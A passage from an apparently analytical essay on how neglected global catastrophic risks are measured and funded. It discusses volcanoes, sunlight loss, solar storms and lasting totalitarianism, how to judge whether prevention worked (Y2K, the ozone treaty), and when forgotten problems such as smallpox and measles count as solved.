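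Other programmes reduce several risks at once. Research on feeding people without much sunlight would help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. If an analyst counts $5 million of this research in the budget for each of the three risks and then adds the budgets together, the total is $10 million too high. If the analyst files the money under agriculture instead, all three risks look more neglected than they are. It makes sense to include all the spending that reduces a risk when measuring attention to that risk, but to count each dollar only once in a grand total.

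Headcounts have the same problems, and they also require deciding who counts as full-time. A seismologist who spends one day a week on very large eruptions is a fifth of a full-time worker by hours, but may contribute more than that if the other four days produce the data used in that work.

A large total can also hide a neglected topic, such as extreme warming within climate research. Bostrom expects new funding for existential risk to worsen this kind of imbalance, because it would go disproportionately to minor dangers that established disciplines can study with familiar methods, and to catastrophes that carry little risk of extinction.

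Press coverage and public concern are less direct measures of how much work is being done on a risk. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, discuss what Bostrom calls the "good-story bias", in which writers choose catastrophes that make engaging stories, and audiences may come to dismiss duller and more realistic ones. A risk can also frighten millions of people without leading anyone to work on it. Recent events also affect what researchers study. In the collection studied by Jehn and colleagues, the number of new documents on pandemics rose in 2020, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed the same.

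### Very large volcanic eruptions

In *Nature* in 2022, the volcanic risk researchers Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani made the best-known case that large eruptions are neglected. According to the University of Cambridge, they put the chance of a magnitude seven eruption in the next hundred years at one in six. Such an eruption is ten to a hundred times larger than the one in Tonga in January 2022. The estimate comes from traces of sulphur in ancient ice, which suggest that one happens every 625 years, twice as often as scientists had thought. The last one, in Indonesia in 1815, killed about 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about one degree. The failed harvests that followed brought famine, violent uprisings and epidemics.

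Mani compares this with the impact of an asteroid a kilometre wide, which would affect the climate in similar ways but is hundreds of times less likely. She says that hundreds of millions of dollars a year nevertheless go towards asteroid threats, while volcano preparedness severely lacks global funding. Comparing the likelihoods is useful, but the budgets are less comparable than they seem. Asteroid money goes mostly to programmes with a global purpose, whereas countries pay for volcano monitoring locally and for their own reasons, so a search for "global" volcano funding will miss most of the money spent on volcanoes.

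Instrument coverage is better evidence of neglect. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and only about a third of that data has reached the global database of volcanic unrest. Geologists have found the source of only a handful of the 97 large eruptions of the last 60,000 years, so dozens of dangerous volcanoes may be unknown. Cassidy argues in *The world's 'hidden' volcanoes pose the greatest risk for global crisis* that modest spending would save the most lives at poorly monitored volcanoes in Latin America, south-east Asia, Africa and the Pacific. Few people in these regions write about catastrophic risk. Sundaram and Mani found that South America accounted for 3.4% of the publications in their Scopus search, and Africa for 1.1%.

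Volcanologists have asked for a dedicated monitoring satellite for over twenty years. *Facilitating Satellite-Based Monitoring of Volcanic Unrest and Eruptions Through Global Cooperation* (Bagnardi, Poland and colleagues, 2026) describes an international initiative to monitor volcanoes from space, which may close part of the gap. Cassidy writes in The Wire that scientists still lack a global system for anticipating how large eruptions will affect climate and harvests. He and Mani also want research into removing or countering the particles that block sunlight, and into manipulating magma below ground. They founded the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, which registered as a British charity on 18 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Global Volcano Risk Alliance* entry.

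The best argument for leaving volcanoes to local authorities is that civilisation has survived them before. Magnitude seven eruptions occur about once every 625 years, so about sixteen have occurred in the last 10,000 years, while the human population grew enormously. The local death toll of the 1815 eruption was far below a tenth of humanity. Ord puts the existential risk from supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the chance of a magnitude seven eruption in a given century is one in six, then fewer than one in 1,600 such eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe.

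Cassidy answers that the world now has eight times the population of 1815 and over forty times the trade, so shocks could spread further. He and Mani expect losses in the trillions of dollars. That is a strong case for better monitoring to protect against a survivable global disaster, but the case for treating volcanoes as a leading threat to humanity's survival is much weaker. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* repeats Ord's estimate that a civilisation-threatening supervolcano is a hundred times more likely than an equally destructive asteroid or comet impact.

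### Loss of sunlight and the food supply

Most deaths after a huge volcanic eruption would probably come from hunger. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war, or dust from an asteroid impact, could also darken the sky for years. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how people could eat if that happened. Its researchers work on "resilient foods" that need little sunlight or tolerate the cold, such as mushrooms, seaweed, and sugar made from wood.

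No single probability describes this danger, because it has several causes, each of which varies in severity. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) consider a supereruption like that of Toba, about 74,000 years ago. They think it unlikely that one would start a thousand years of glaciation, but plausible that it would cool the world by around 10 degrees over a period of years. That is ten times the cooling of 1815 and would devastate agriculture.

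This is the least neglected of the four quiet risks by paper count. Food security has had its own cluster in the catastrophe literature since 2015, and Jehn and colleagues note that the field's founding works directly inspired it. However, Jehn, the review's lead author, works at ALLFED, so he was well placed to notice this literature. The paper count also doesn't measure practical preparation, which is still missing: building pilot plants, testing how quickly factories could switch to making food, and agreeing in advance how countries would share what they had.

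A plan for feeding people without sunlight has the unusual advantage of working whatever darkened the sky. A sceptic could reply that preventing a nuclear war is better than preparing for the famine after one, but nobody can prevent an eruption at present. The sceptic could add that high prices would give farmers and companies a strong reason to improvise, but a factory that takes two years to build is of little use to people whose food runs out after one year.

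Denkenberger and colleagues compared resilient foods with AI safety and concluded that money for resilient foods would probably do more good. Their models relied on a survey of risk researchers and on one author's judgement, and Denkenberger is a founder of ALLFED. I would treat the result as a reason to look closely at a small field, not as a settled ranking.

### Severe solar storms

The Sun sometimes throws out clouds of magnetised gas. When one hits the Earth's magnetic field, it drives electric currents through long power lines, which can trip or damage the grid. One such storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. The storm of 1859 was stronger, but the telegraph was the only large electrical network it could disrupt.

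Estimates of how often such a storm will return differ widely. Pete Riley, a space physicist, calculated in 2012 that the chance of another storm on the scale of 1859 was about 12% per decade. David Moriña and colleagues put it between about 0.5% and 2% in 2019, using a different statistical model. At these rates, the chance over a century is anywhere from about 5% to about 70%.

Solar storms receive little attention from people who study human extinction, but that is a poor measure of the total effort. Weather agencies forecast them every day for power companies, airlines and satellite operators, all of which would lose money in a bad storm. The gaps are in preparing for a blackout that lasts months. Large transformers are often custom-built and can take a year or more to replace, and a city without electricity soon has trouble pumping water and storing food.

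Sundaram and Mani cite a 2025 study in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh judges the existential potential of space weather, volcanoes and asteroids to be low. For space weather, that seems reasonable, because a storm would directly harm almost no one on the ground. The number of later deaths would depend on how much equipment the storm destroyed and how quickly engineers could restore power. Research on those two questions would do more to show whether the risk is neglected than another estimate of how often storms occur.

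### Lasting totalitarian rule

Bostrom suggests that universal surveillance and mind-altering drugs might make a worldwide dictatorship impossible to overthrow. He lists totalitarianism among risks that matter far more than the ones researchers find convenient to study.

In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more, which is about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. There is little reason to think that anyone could do much better than his guess, because nobody has a record from which to calculate the odds.

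Effort to prevent a permanent dictatorship is equally hard to count. Governments, charities, courts and journalists spend a great deal on defending democracy and civil liberties, and some of that work makes such a dictatorship less likely. But very little of it deals with what could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictatorships ended partly because rulers died, officials defected, or a rival state survived outside their control. We know little about which technologies would remove those weaknesses, or how to build safeguards against such technologies in advance.

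Some of the danger of dictatorship could come from attempts to reduce other risks. Bostrom says that preventing some future catastrophes might require states to monitor every significant group or individual in their territory. He also warns that worldwide monitoring without adequate safeguards would itself create a serious existential risk. A few people examining such proposals might therefore do more good than a large separate campaign against dictatorship.

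A lasting global dictatorship may deserve little attention because it would require a world government, technology that doesn't yet exist and a regime that makes no fatal mistake for centuries. Defenders of democracy are also already working against its early stages. These are good reasons not to start a crash programme, but they are less persuasive against modest research, because nobody would be free to study how to remove such a regime once it existed.

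### Why people ignore these risks

Bostrom's main explanation is that protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude others from it and one person's safety doesn't use up anyone else's. Suppose a warning system costs $100 million and would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, shared among countries in proportion to their economies. A country with 1% of the world economy would gain $50 million, so it has no reason to build the system alone. A country with 25% would gain $1.25 billion, so it should build the system even if no other country pays.

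So the public-good argument explains inaction by small countries better than inaction by large ones, at least where one country can do the job alone. Bostrom himself observes that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole world. He thinks controlling dangerous technology is harder, because a single country that refuses to join could cancel the benefits.

Neglecting future generations worsens the underinvestment, since even a world government would count only the benefits to its living citizens. But this can't explain very low spending either. In a country of 100 million people, a programme that lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in a million prevents 100 expected deaths among people alive today. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use to assess regulations, the programme is worth $1 billion even to a government that ignores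 foreigners and future generations.

People neglect some catastrophic risks partly because they judge danger by what they can remember. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called the resulting neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource through everyday overuse. He was describing dangers so rare that people have no experience to draw on, and so large that concern stops growing with the number of victims. The threat of lawsuits doesn't help much, because a catastrophe could bankrupt whoever caused it and destroy the courts as well.

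The history of spending fits his account. By Posner's figures, spending on terrorism defence more than tripled after the attacks of 2001, whereas nobody alive remembers the Tambora eruption of 1815. Bostrom adds that we can't learn from extinction by trial and error, since nobody would be left to apply the lesson. But he also warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or repression, so some resistance to alarming claims is healthy.

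Responsibility is also often unclear. Depending on the country, volcano monitoring belongs to officials in charge of mining, civil protection or science, and it competes with their other priorities. Neither agriculture nor defence ministries are clearly responsible for hunger after a loss of sunlight, because the former plan for ordinary bad harvests and the latter for war. An office for preventing permanent dictatorship would have to answer to the government it was monitoring.

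The United States tried to assign some of this responsibility in 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act requires disaster planners to assess dangers that could cause widespread infrastructure failure or seriously harm civilisation. It names supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, sudden climate change and emerging technologies as examples, but not solar storms or totalitarian rule. Sundaram and Mani note that the criteria for this list are unclear.

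## How can we tell whether prevention worked when nothing happened?

When a government pays to prevent a catastrophe and the catastrophe doesn't happen, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the spending prevented it or it was never going to happen.

Suppose a flood does $2 billion of damage to a city behind levees. Without the levees, it might have done $100 billion of damage, or the same $2 billion. The observed damage is the same in both cases, and people who judge the threat by that damage will think the levees were a waste of money. This is the preparedness paradox, the tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept its harm small.

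The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Anyone who sells protection can take credit for each year without a disaster, whether or not there was a threat. To judge whether the work prevented anything, we need to know what would have happened without it, and we can learn very little about that from the absence of a disaster.

### Fifty quiet years

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance of fifty years without it is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance is about 95%. Fifty years without the disaster are therefore only weak evidence for the lower risk, because they are about 1.6 times as likely under it as under the higher one.

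Suppose the risk of a disaster was 1% a year when a prevention programme began fifty years ago, and none has happened since. The programme's supporters believe it cut the risk to 0.1% a year, and its critics believe it changed nothing. Someone who initially gave each side a 50% chance of being right should now give the supporters 61%. The evidence would favour the supporters by 20 to 1 only after about 330 years without a disaster. A single disaster would count for much more than a quiet year, because it is ten times as likely if the critics are right.

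Fifty years without a catastrophe does not rule out a high annual risk. If the risk were 5.8% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of no catastrophe in that time.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to count them

Geological records cover far more than fifty years, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to study them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the historical record therefore underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

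The paper's example is an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets like the Earth, on average 500 would have no eruption and 50 would have one that people survive. People would therefore remain on 550 planets, only one in eleven of which had an eruption. Observers who took one in eleven as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

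In general the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, where P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance of surviving it. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in the record for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply the argument to large impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, where scientists estimate these risks from traces left on Earth.

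Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument considers only part of the evidence. He agrees that survivors will tend to find unusually few eruptions in their past. But their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

Extending the example to eleven periods of a million years shows how. The record contains one eruption, which people survived, and they want to know whether the chance per period is one in two or one in eleven. At one in two, about one planet in 700 would still have people after eleven periods, compared with 39% at one in eleven, so survival is about 280 times as likely at the lower chance. But among the surviving planets, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher chance, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, these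 give odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of one in eleven, the same odds as a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses would give.

Teruji Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's whole history. Unlike a human historian, she could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, but the two have the same facts about eruptions. Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate. He expects some philosophers to dispute how he treats chances that affect how many people exist. His reply is persuasive, because anyone who rejects it must let ordinary reasoning about a coin toss depend on whether the toss changes the size of the population.

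If he is right, a long record of survival is strong evidence. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If nature had a 0.007% chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. Fifty quiet years are weak evidence simply because fifty years is a short time. But the long record covers only natural dangers, and even for those it can't show what a recent programme achieved.

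### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, programmers used to store years as two digits, so many computers would have treated the year 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s, people feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would all fail at once when 2000 began. Companies and governments spent years looking for the faults. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the threat had been a myth or a scam.

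In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) puts the worldwide cost of Y2K at $300–500 billion, but warns that the evidence is poor. By one set of estimates, Venezuela spent $100 million in 1999 alone, Italy spent $2.5 billion and the United States spent $34 billion. The number of telephone lines is a rough guide to how much equipment each country had to check, and spending per line was about $38, $97 and $195 respectively. Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, so he has an interest in defending the effort.

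The best evidence comes from tests in which engineers set a clock forward and saw systems fail, because those results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the danger. According to Thomas, who takes several of his cases from press reports, a Swedish nuclear utility ran such a test in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. When Chrysler tried it at an assembly plant, the security system didn't let anyone in or out. The British Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire.

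Two sister aluminium plants that used the same software provide something close to a controlled experiment. On 31 December 1996, one plant shut down and damaged its own equipment because the software couldn't handle the 366th day of a leap year. Operators at the other plant, in Tasmania, heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand, which saved millions of dollars. The fault involved a leap year rather than two-digit years, but the comparison shows how much damage a warning could prevent.

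But most equipment was fine. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a fault. At that rate, testing every controller pays only if a failure costs more than about 250 times as much as a test. A failure in a reactor or a production line that might undercook food easily costs that much. A taxi meter failure probably doesn't, so the owner would have done better to wait and see whether the meter broke.

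Some Y2K failures happened despite the preparations. Martyn Thomas lists reports of fifteen reactor shutdowns in four countries, an oil pumping station that stopped and cut off Istanbul's supply, and wind-shear alarms that failed at six American airports. The Pentagon lost the ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair. In Britain, software used in nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

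These failures show that the problem was real, but they were isolated, and staff corrected many of them within hours. The faults people repaired in advance would probably have been more serious, because organisations checked their most important systems first and the faults that remained were mostly in less important ones.

Sceptics have a stronger argument in the fact that South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little about Y2K and got away with it, a point conceded in an article in The Conversation that defends the effort. Martyn Thomas lists problems in South Korea that include a heating failure in about 900 apartments and a court that summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900. The economist John Quiggin concluded in 2005 that most of the money had been unproductive or misdirected. Thomas himself admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. Some suppliers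 refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would replace it.

The Conversation answers that the repairs spread: once a manufacturer corrected its software, customers in Seoul could use the same correction as customers in Chicago. Thomas adds that automated tools cut the cost of repairing a line of code from $1–2 in 1996 to a few cents, so late starters could catch up cheaply. South Korea benefited from work done elsewhere, so it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

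But the comparison is still evidence about marginal value. If countries that spent little of their own money did about as well as those that spent a lot, the last few billion dollars spent in the richest countries probably achieved little. Even this is uncertain, because the countries that depended most on computers had more to lose and also tended to spend the most. Most plausibly, the early work on shared software and critical systems was well worth its cost, while much of the later checking was not. Total spending also overstates the price of prevention, because part of it paid for new equipment that companies would have bought a few years later anyway.

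### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight frees their chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. In 1985, British researchers reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs.

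Scientists could measure this danger continuously, unlike the year 2000 problem. The concentration of CFC-11, one of the most damaging of these gases, peaked at about 268 parts per trillion in the early 1990s and had fallen to about 220 by 2022. It falls slowly because the gas stays in the air for about fifty years. Ozone has started to recover, but the Antarctic hole varies so much in size with the weather that a few good or bad years prove little. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. For now, measurements of the gases are a clearer sign that the treaty is working than measurements of the ozone it is meant to protect.

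In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) estimated what regulation prevented by modelling a world in which production of these chemicals grew by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost about two-thirds of its ozone, and people in cities such as Washington would burn after five minutes in the sun. In the model, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058. Someone who had monitored only that layer could have mistaken decades of stable ozone for safety.

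The model probably overstates what the treaty achieved. Growth of 3% a year from 1987 to 2065 means a tenfold increase in production, and people would surely have acted once they started getting sunburned within minutes. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. So the model estimates the harm of never acting, whereas the treaty's contribution is the harm avoided by acting in 1987 instead of whenever governments would otherwise have acted. That could still be enormous, because CFCs stay in the air so long that a twenty-year delay would have done damage for generations.

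The geology blog post *It's official* points out that the model leaves out how the extra CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, would affect sea temperatures, and how the extra ultraviolet light would affect the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. Neither omission casts much doubt on the main result. Richard Stolarski, who worked on the model, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it has.

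Scientists also found evidence that someone was breaking the Montreal Protocol, which had banned nearly all production of CFC-11 from 2010. Countries were reporting almost none, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the gas's concentration in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators couldn't easily explain the change, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The team estimated the extra emissions at about 13,000 tonnes a year, an increase of roughly a quarter.

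In 2019, researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase in global CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and global emissions fell to roughly their earlier level within about a year.

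Scientists detected the CFC-11 violation, which shows they can catch cheating on this scale, so the earlier years in which CFC-11 levels fell as expected are good evidence that countries were complying. Official production reports would have looked the same whether or not anyone was cheating. But detecting the violation took about five years, which would be far too slow for a danger that could kill people in weeks.

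### Ranking the evidence

Different kinds of evidence are available for different dangers. From strongest to weakest, they are roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tests with and without the fix | Setting a reactor's clock forward | Reveals one system's faults, but not how failures would spread |
| Measurements of what causes the harm | CFC-11 in the air | Useful only if scientists know how the cause leads to the harm |
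| Counts of near misses and small accidents | Date failures during the 1990s | Prevention may affect near misses and disasters differently |
| Comparisons of places that did more and less | South Korea and the United States | The benefits spread, and the places differ in other ways |
| Models of a world without prevention | The unregulated ozone layer | Someone has to guess what people would have done instead |
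| A quiet record | Fifty years without a disaster | Nearly as likely if the prevention failed |

This ranking of evidence isn't fixed. A careful model can be better evidence than a careless comparison, and a record without incidents becomes strong evidence if it is long enough. Testimony from the people who did the work should rank near the bottom, except where they admit something against their own interest, as Martyn Thomas does about the exaggeration.

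Near misses can make even a short record informative. If the yearly risk of disaster is either 1% or 0.1%, as before, and near misses are ten times as common as disasters, fifty years without a near miss would have a probability of about 0.5% at the 1% risk and 61% at the 0.1% risk. The evidence would then favour the lower risk by about 117 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1 from the absence of disasters alone. This works only if prevention reduces near misses and disasters in the same proportion. A programme that catches mistakes at the last moment could prevent every disaster without reducing near misses.

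For many catastrophic risks, researchers can directly test only parts of the problem. Engineers can test whether a laboratory's air filters work, but nobody can rerun the past fifty years without biosafety rules. The case for biosafety rules has to combine tests of the parts with weaker evidence about the rules' overall effect.

### Why prevention earns so little credit

Even where the evidence is good, politicians may gain nothing from acting on it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined how the vote for the president's party in about 3,100 counties changed with federal disaster spending over the three years before each American presidential election from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for the year, so that permanent local differences and national swings would not distort the result.

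Raising a county's disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They detected no gain in votes from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

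They also found that counties suffered less damage after the government spent more on preparedness. They estimate that each $1 prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Their standard error implies a wide range for the $7 figure, from about $1.60 to $13. They also accept that the next dollar would prevent somewhat less damage than these averages if the government had already funded the most urgent projects.

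The preparedness paradox may explain the votes, since people can't see a flood that was prevented. But voters may also simply have liked receiving money. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no detectable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris, although they could see it was useful.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on it, even at the expense of relief or other programmes, and they rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as those on other subjects. They suggest that voters seldom hear about preventive work, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. Both sets of findings could then be right,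 since people learn from a survey about a policy they might never notice during a real campaign. If so, politicians could earn more credit for prevention by publicising it.

Companies have a similar problem. The title of Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They did more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and modelled why companies' improvement programmes so often fail. Employees can spend an hour on production or on maintenance and improvement. If they skip maintenance, output rises immediately, and the machines get worse only later.

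In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers want six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two by taking fewer breaks and the other four by spending less time on training and improvement. The managers can't see where the hours came from, so they think their pressure motivated people three times as much as it did. When productivity falls months later, they blame the workers and apply more pressure. The company promotes people who rescue failing projects, and they in turn promote others like themselves.

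Case studies like these can't show how common the pattern is. But it requires only a delay between cutting maintenance and the resulting harm, and with rare catastrophes that delay can be longer than an official's career. Suppose the city stops maintaining levees that had cut the yearly risk of a great flood from 1% to 0.1%, and the risk immediately returns to 1%. The city still has about a 90% chance of avoiding a great flood for the next ten years, and its officials can point to the money they saved each year.

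## When does a problem that people have forgotten count as solved?

Suppose two cities have small flood budgets and haven't flooded for fifty years. Engineers diverted the river from the first city long ago, so it doesn't need levees. The second city still needs them, but its crews stopped repairing them last year. Officials in both cities think the problem is over, but only those in the first city are right.

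From the outside, at least four situations look like this. In each, few people work on the danger and nothing has gone wrong lately.

| Situation | Example | Risk ten years after all work stops |
|---|---|---|
| People removed the cause | Smallpox in nature | Still close to zero |
| People hold the cause down by upkeep | Measles in the Americas | Much higher |
| Researchers measured the danger and found it small | An atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere | Still small, unless conditions change |
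| The danger was never large | Poison gas from a comet's tail | Still small |

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, worried that the explosion might set off a reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. In 1910, when the Earth was about to pass through the tail of Halley's comet, some people bought pills to protect themselves from a poisonous gas in the tail. The gas was far too thin to hurt anyone.

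Neither danger was ever large, but only the physicists had good grounds for thinking so. "It was probably always nothing" is a guess until someone has studied the danger.

A forgotten problem is solved if the risk would still be low some years after all work on it stopped, even if that work isn't what lowered the risk. If the risk would rise again, people are only containing the problem. "All work" includes routine jobs that nobody thinks of as preventing a catastrophe, such as vaccinating babies or guarding a laboratory door.

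### Ten years without upkeep

Suppose a disaster would have a 1% chance of happening each year if nobody did anything, and prevention cuts this by 95%, to 0.05%. If upkeep then stops and the protection loses a tenth of its strength each year, the annual risk after n years is

1% × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ).

After ten years, about 35% of the protection remains (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so it removes only 33% of the original risk instead of 95%. The annual risk is then about 0.67%, about 13 times what it was when the work stopped.

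The result depends heavily on how fast the protection decays, which nobody can see from today's risk:

| Protection lost each year | Annual risk now | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.67% | 0.96% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

Even with a 10% annual decay, the chance of a disaster in the first ten years is only about 4%, compared with 0.5% with upkeep. People therefore could not tell from a decade without a disaster that the danger had grown thirteenfold.

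Whether to call such a problem solved also depends on whether someone is deciding to add money or to cut it. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the expected toll with upkeep is 5,000 deaths a year. Doubling the budget might halve that, preventing 2,500 expected deaths a year. Ending the upkeep would add about 62,000 expected deaths a year by the tenth year. A donor might therefore reasonably fund something else, but a finance minister looking for savings should keep paying for the upkeep.

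### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The virus infects only humans, so it could not survive in nature once vaccinators had stopped it from spreading between people. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries that still vaccinated routinely then stopped.

People removed the cause of smallpox from nature, but two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially still hold the virus, and keeping it contained takes continuing work. In 1978, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, and some still held live virus. Destroying every known vial would no longer rule out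 a return, because in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered.

Ending vaccination also means that a release would now do more damage, because most people alive today were born after vaccination stopped and have no immunity. The vaccine also gave some protection against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox that spreads from animals. In 2010, the epidemiologist Anne Rimoin and her colleagues reported that mpox was about twenty times as common in part of the Democratic Republic of Congo as it had been in the 1980s.

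Still, the old vaccine killed about one in every million first-time recipients, so vaccinating all 130 million babies now born each year would kill about 130 of them. If a release would kill 10 million unprotected people and vaccination would prevent all those deaths, it would save more people than it killed as long as the annual chance of a release was above about 1 in 77,000, which is a low threshold. But the vaccine also works when doctors give it within a few days of exposure, so a stockpile can provide much of the benefit without harming anyone in advance. Ending vaccination was therefore reasonable, provided that somebody keeps replacing the old doses.

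### Measles

Eradicating a disease means getting rid of it everywhere, whereas eliminating it means stopping its continuous spread in one country or region. The United States eliminated measles in 2000, and the Americas became the first region to do so in 2016. Travellers kept bringing the virus in, but so many people were immune that the resulting outbreaks died out.

Canada had only 16 measles cases from 2020 to 2023, according to Gavi's *Canada loses its official measles free status*. An outbreak that began in October 2024 then infected more than 5,000 people. In November 2025, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the regional arm of the World Health Organization, concluded that measles had been spreading in Canada for at least 12 months. Canada lost its elimination status, and the Americas as a whole lost theirs as a result (PAHO, 2025).

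On 17 November 2026, PAHO (2026) announced that Bolivia, Mexico and the United States had also lost their measles elimination status. By then, the region had recorded 58,213 cases, about four and a half times as many as a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026). The United States had 5,412 cases, its highest count since 1991, and ten people had died there in 2026. Canada declared its outbreak over in October, but it must go 12 months without transmission to regain its status, and PAHO will review its data in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *US and Mexico lose long-standing measles elimination status as disease spreads* (2026).

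Before this, vaccination coverage among American children starting school had fallen by less than three percentage points, from 95.2% in 2019–2020 to 92.4% in 2025–2026. One person with measles can infect up to 18 others if nobody is immune. At the earlier coverage, 4.8% of people would be susceptible, so each case would infect up to 18 × 0.048, or about 0.86 others, and outbreaks would shrink. At the later coverage, 7.6% would be susceptible, so each case would infect up to about 1.37 others, and outbreaks could grow. This assumes that the vaccine always works, that everyone mixes evenly, and that the whole population is vaccinated at the same rate as the children, none of which is true. Unvaccinated people often live close together, so outbreaks can start in some communities even when the national average is above 95%. But the calculation shows why health officials aim for 95%, and why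 a gradual fall in vaccination can lead to a sudden rise in cases.

More measles infections abroad start more outbreaks in the United States, and American officials have pointed out that other countries are struggling with the disease as well. But those outbreaks can't continue for a year unless the virus keeps reaching people who aren't immune. In the Americas in 2025, 89% of cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown.

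The trouble was foreseeable from vaccination rates. The Americas regained measles elimination status in 2024, after Venezuela had lost its status in 2018 and Brazil in 2019. That year, only 79% of children in the region received the second dose of the measles vaccine. Elimination status depended on whether the virus was spreading, so the region could qualify even though its vaccination coverage was far below target.

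PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said that measles elimination "is not a trophy that is won once", according to Gulf News' *Measles is no longer considered 'eliminated' in the US and Mexico*. Countries that lose this status can regain it. Health workers still have an effective vaccine and know how to use it, and Bolivia reported that its cases had fallen by 83% during 2026, according to CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades*.

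### Fogbank

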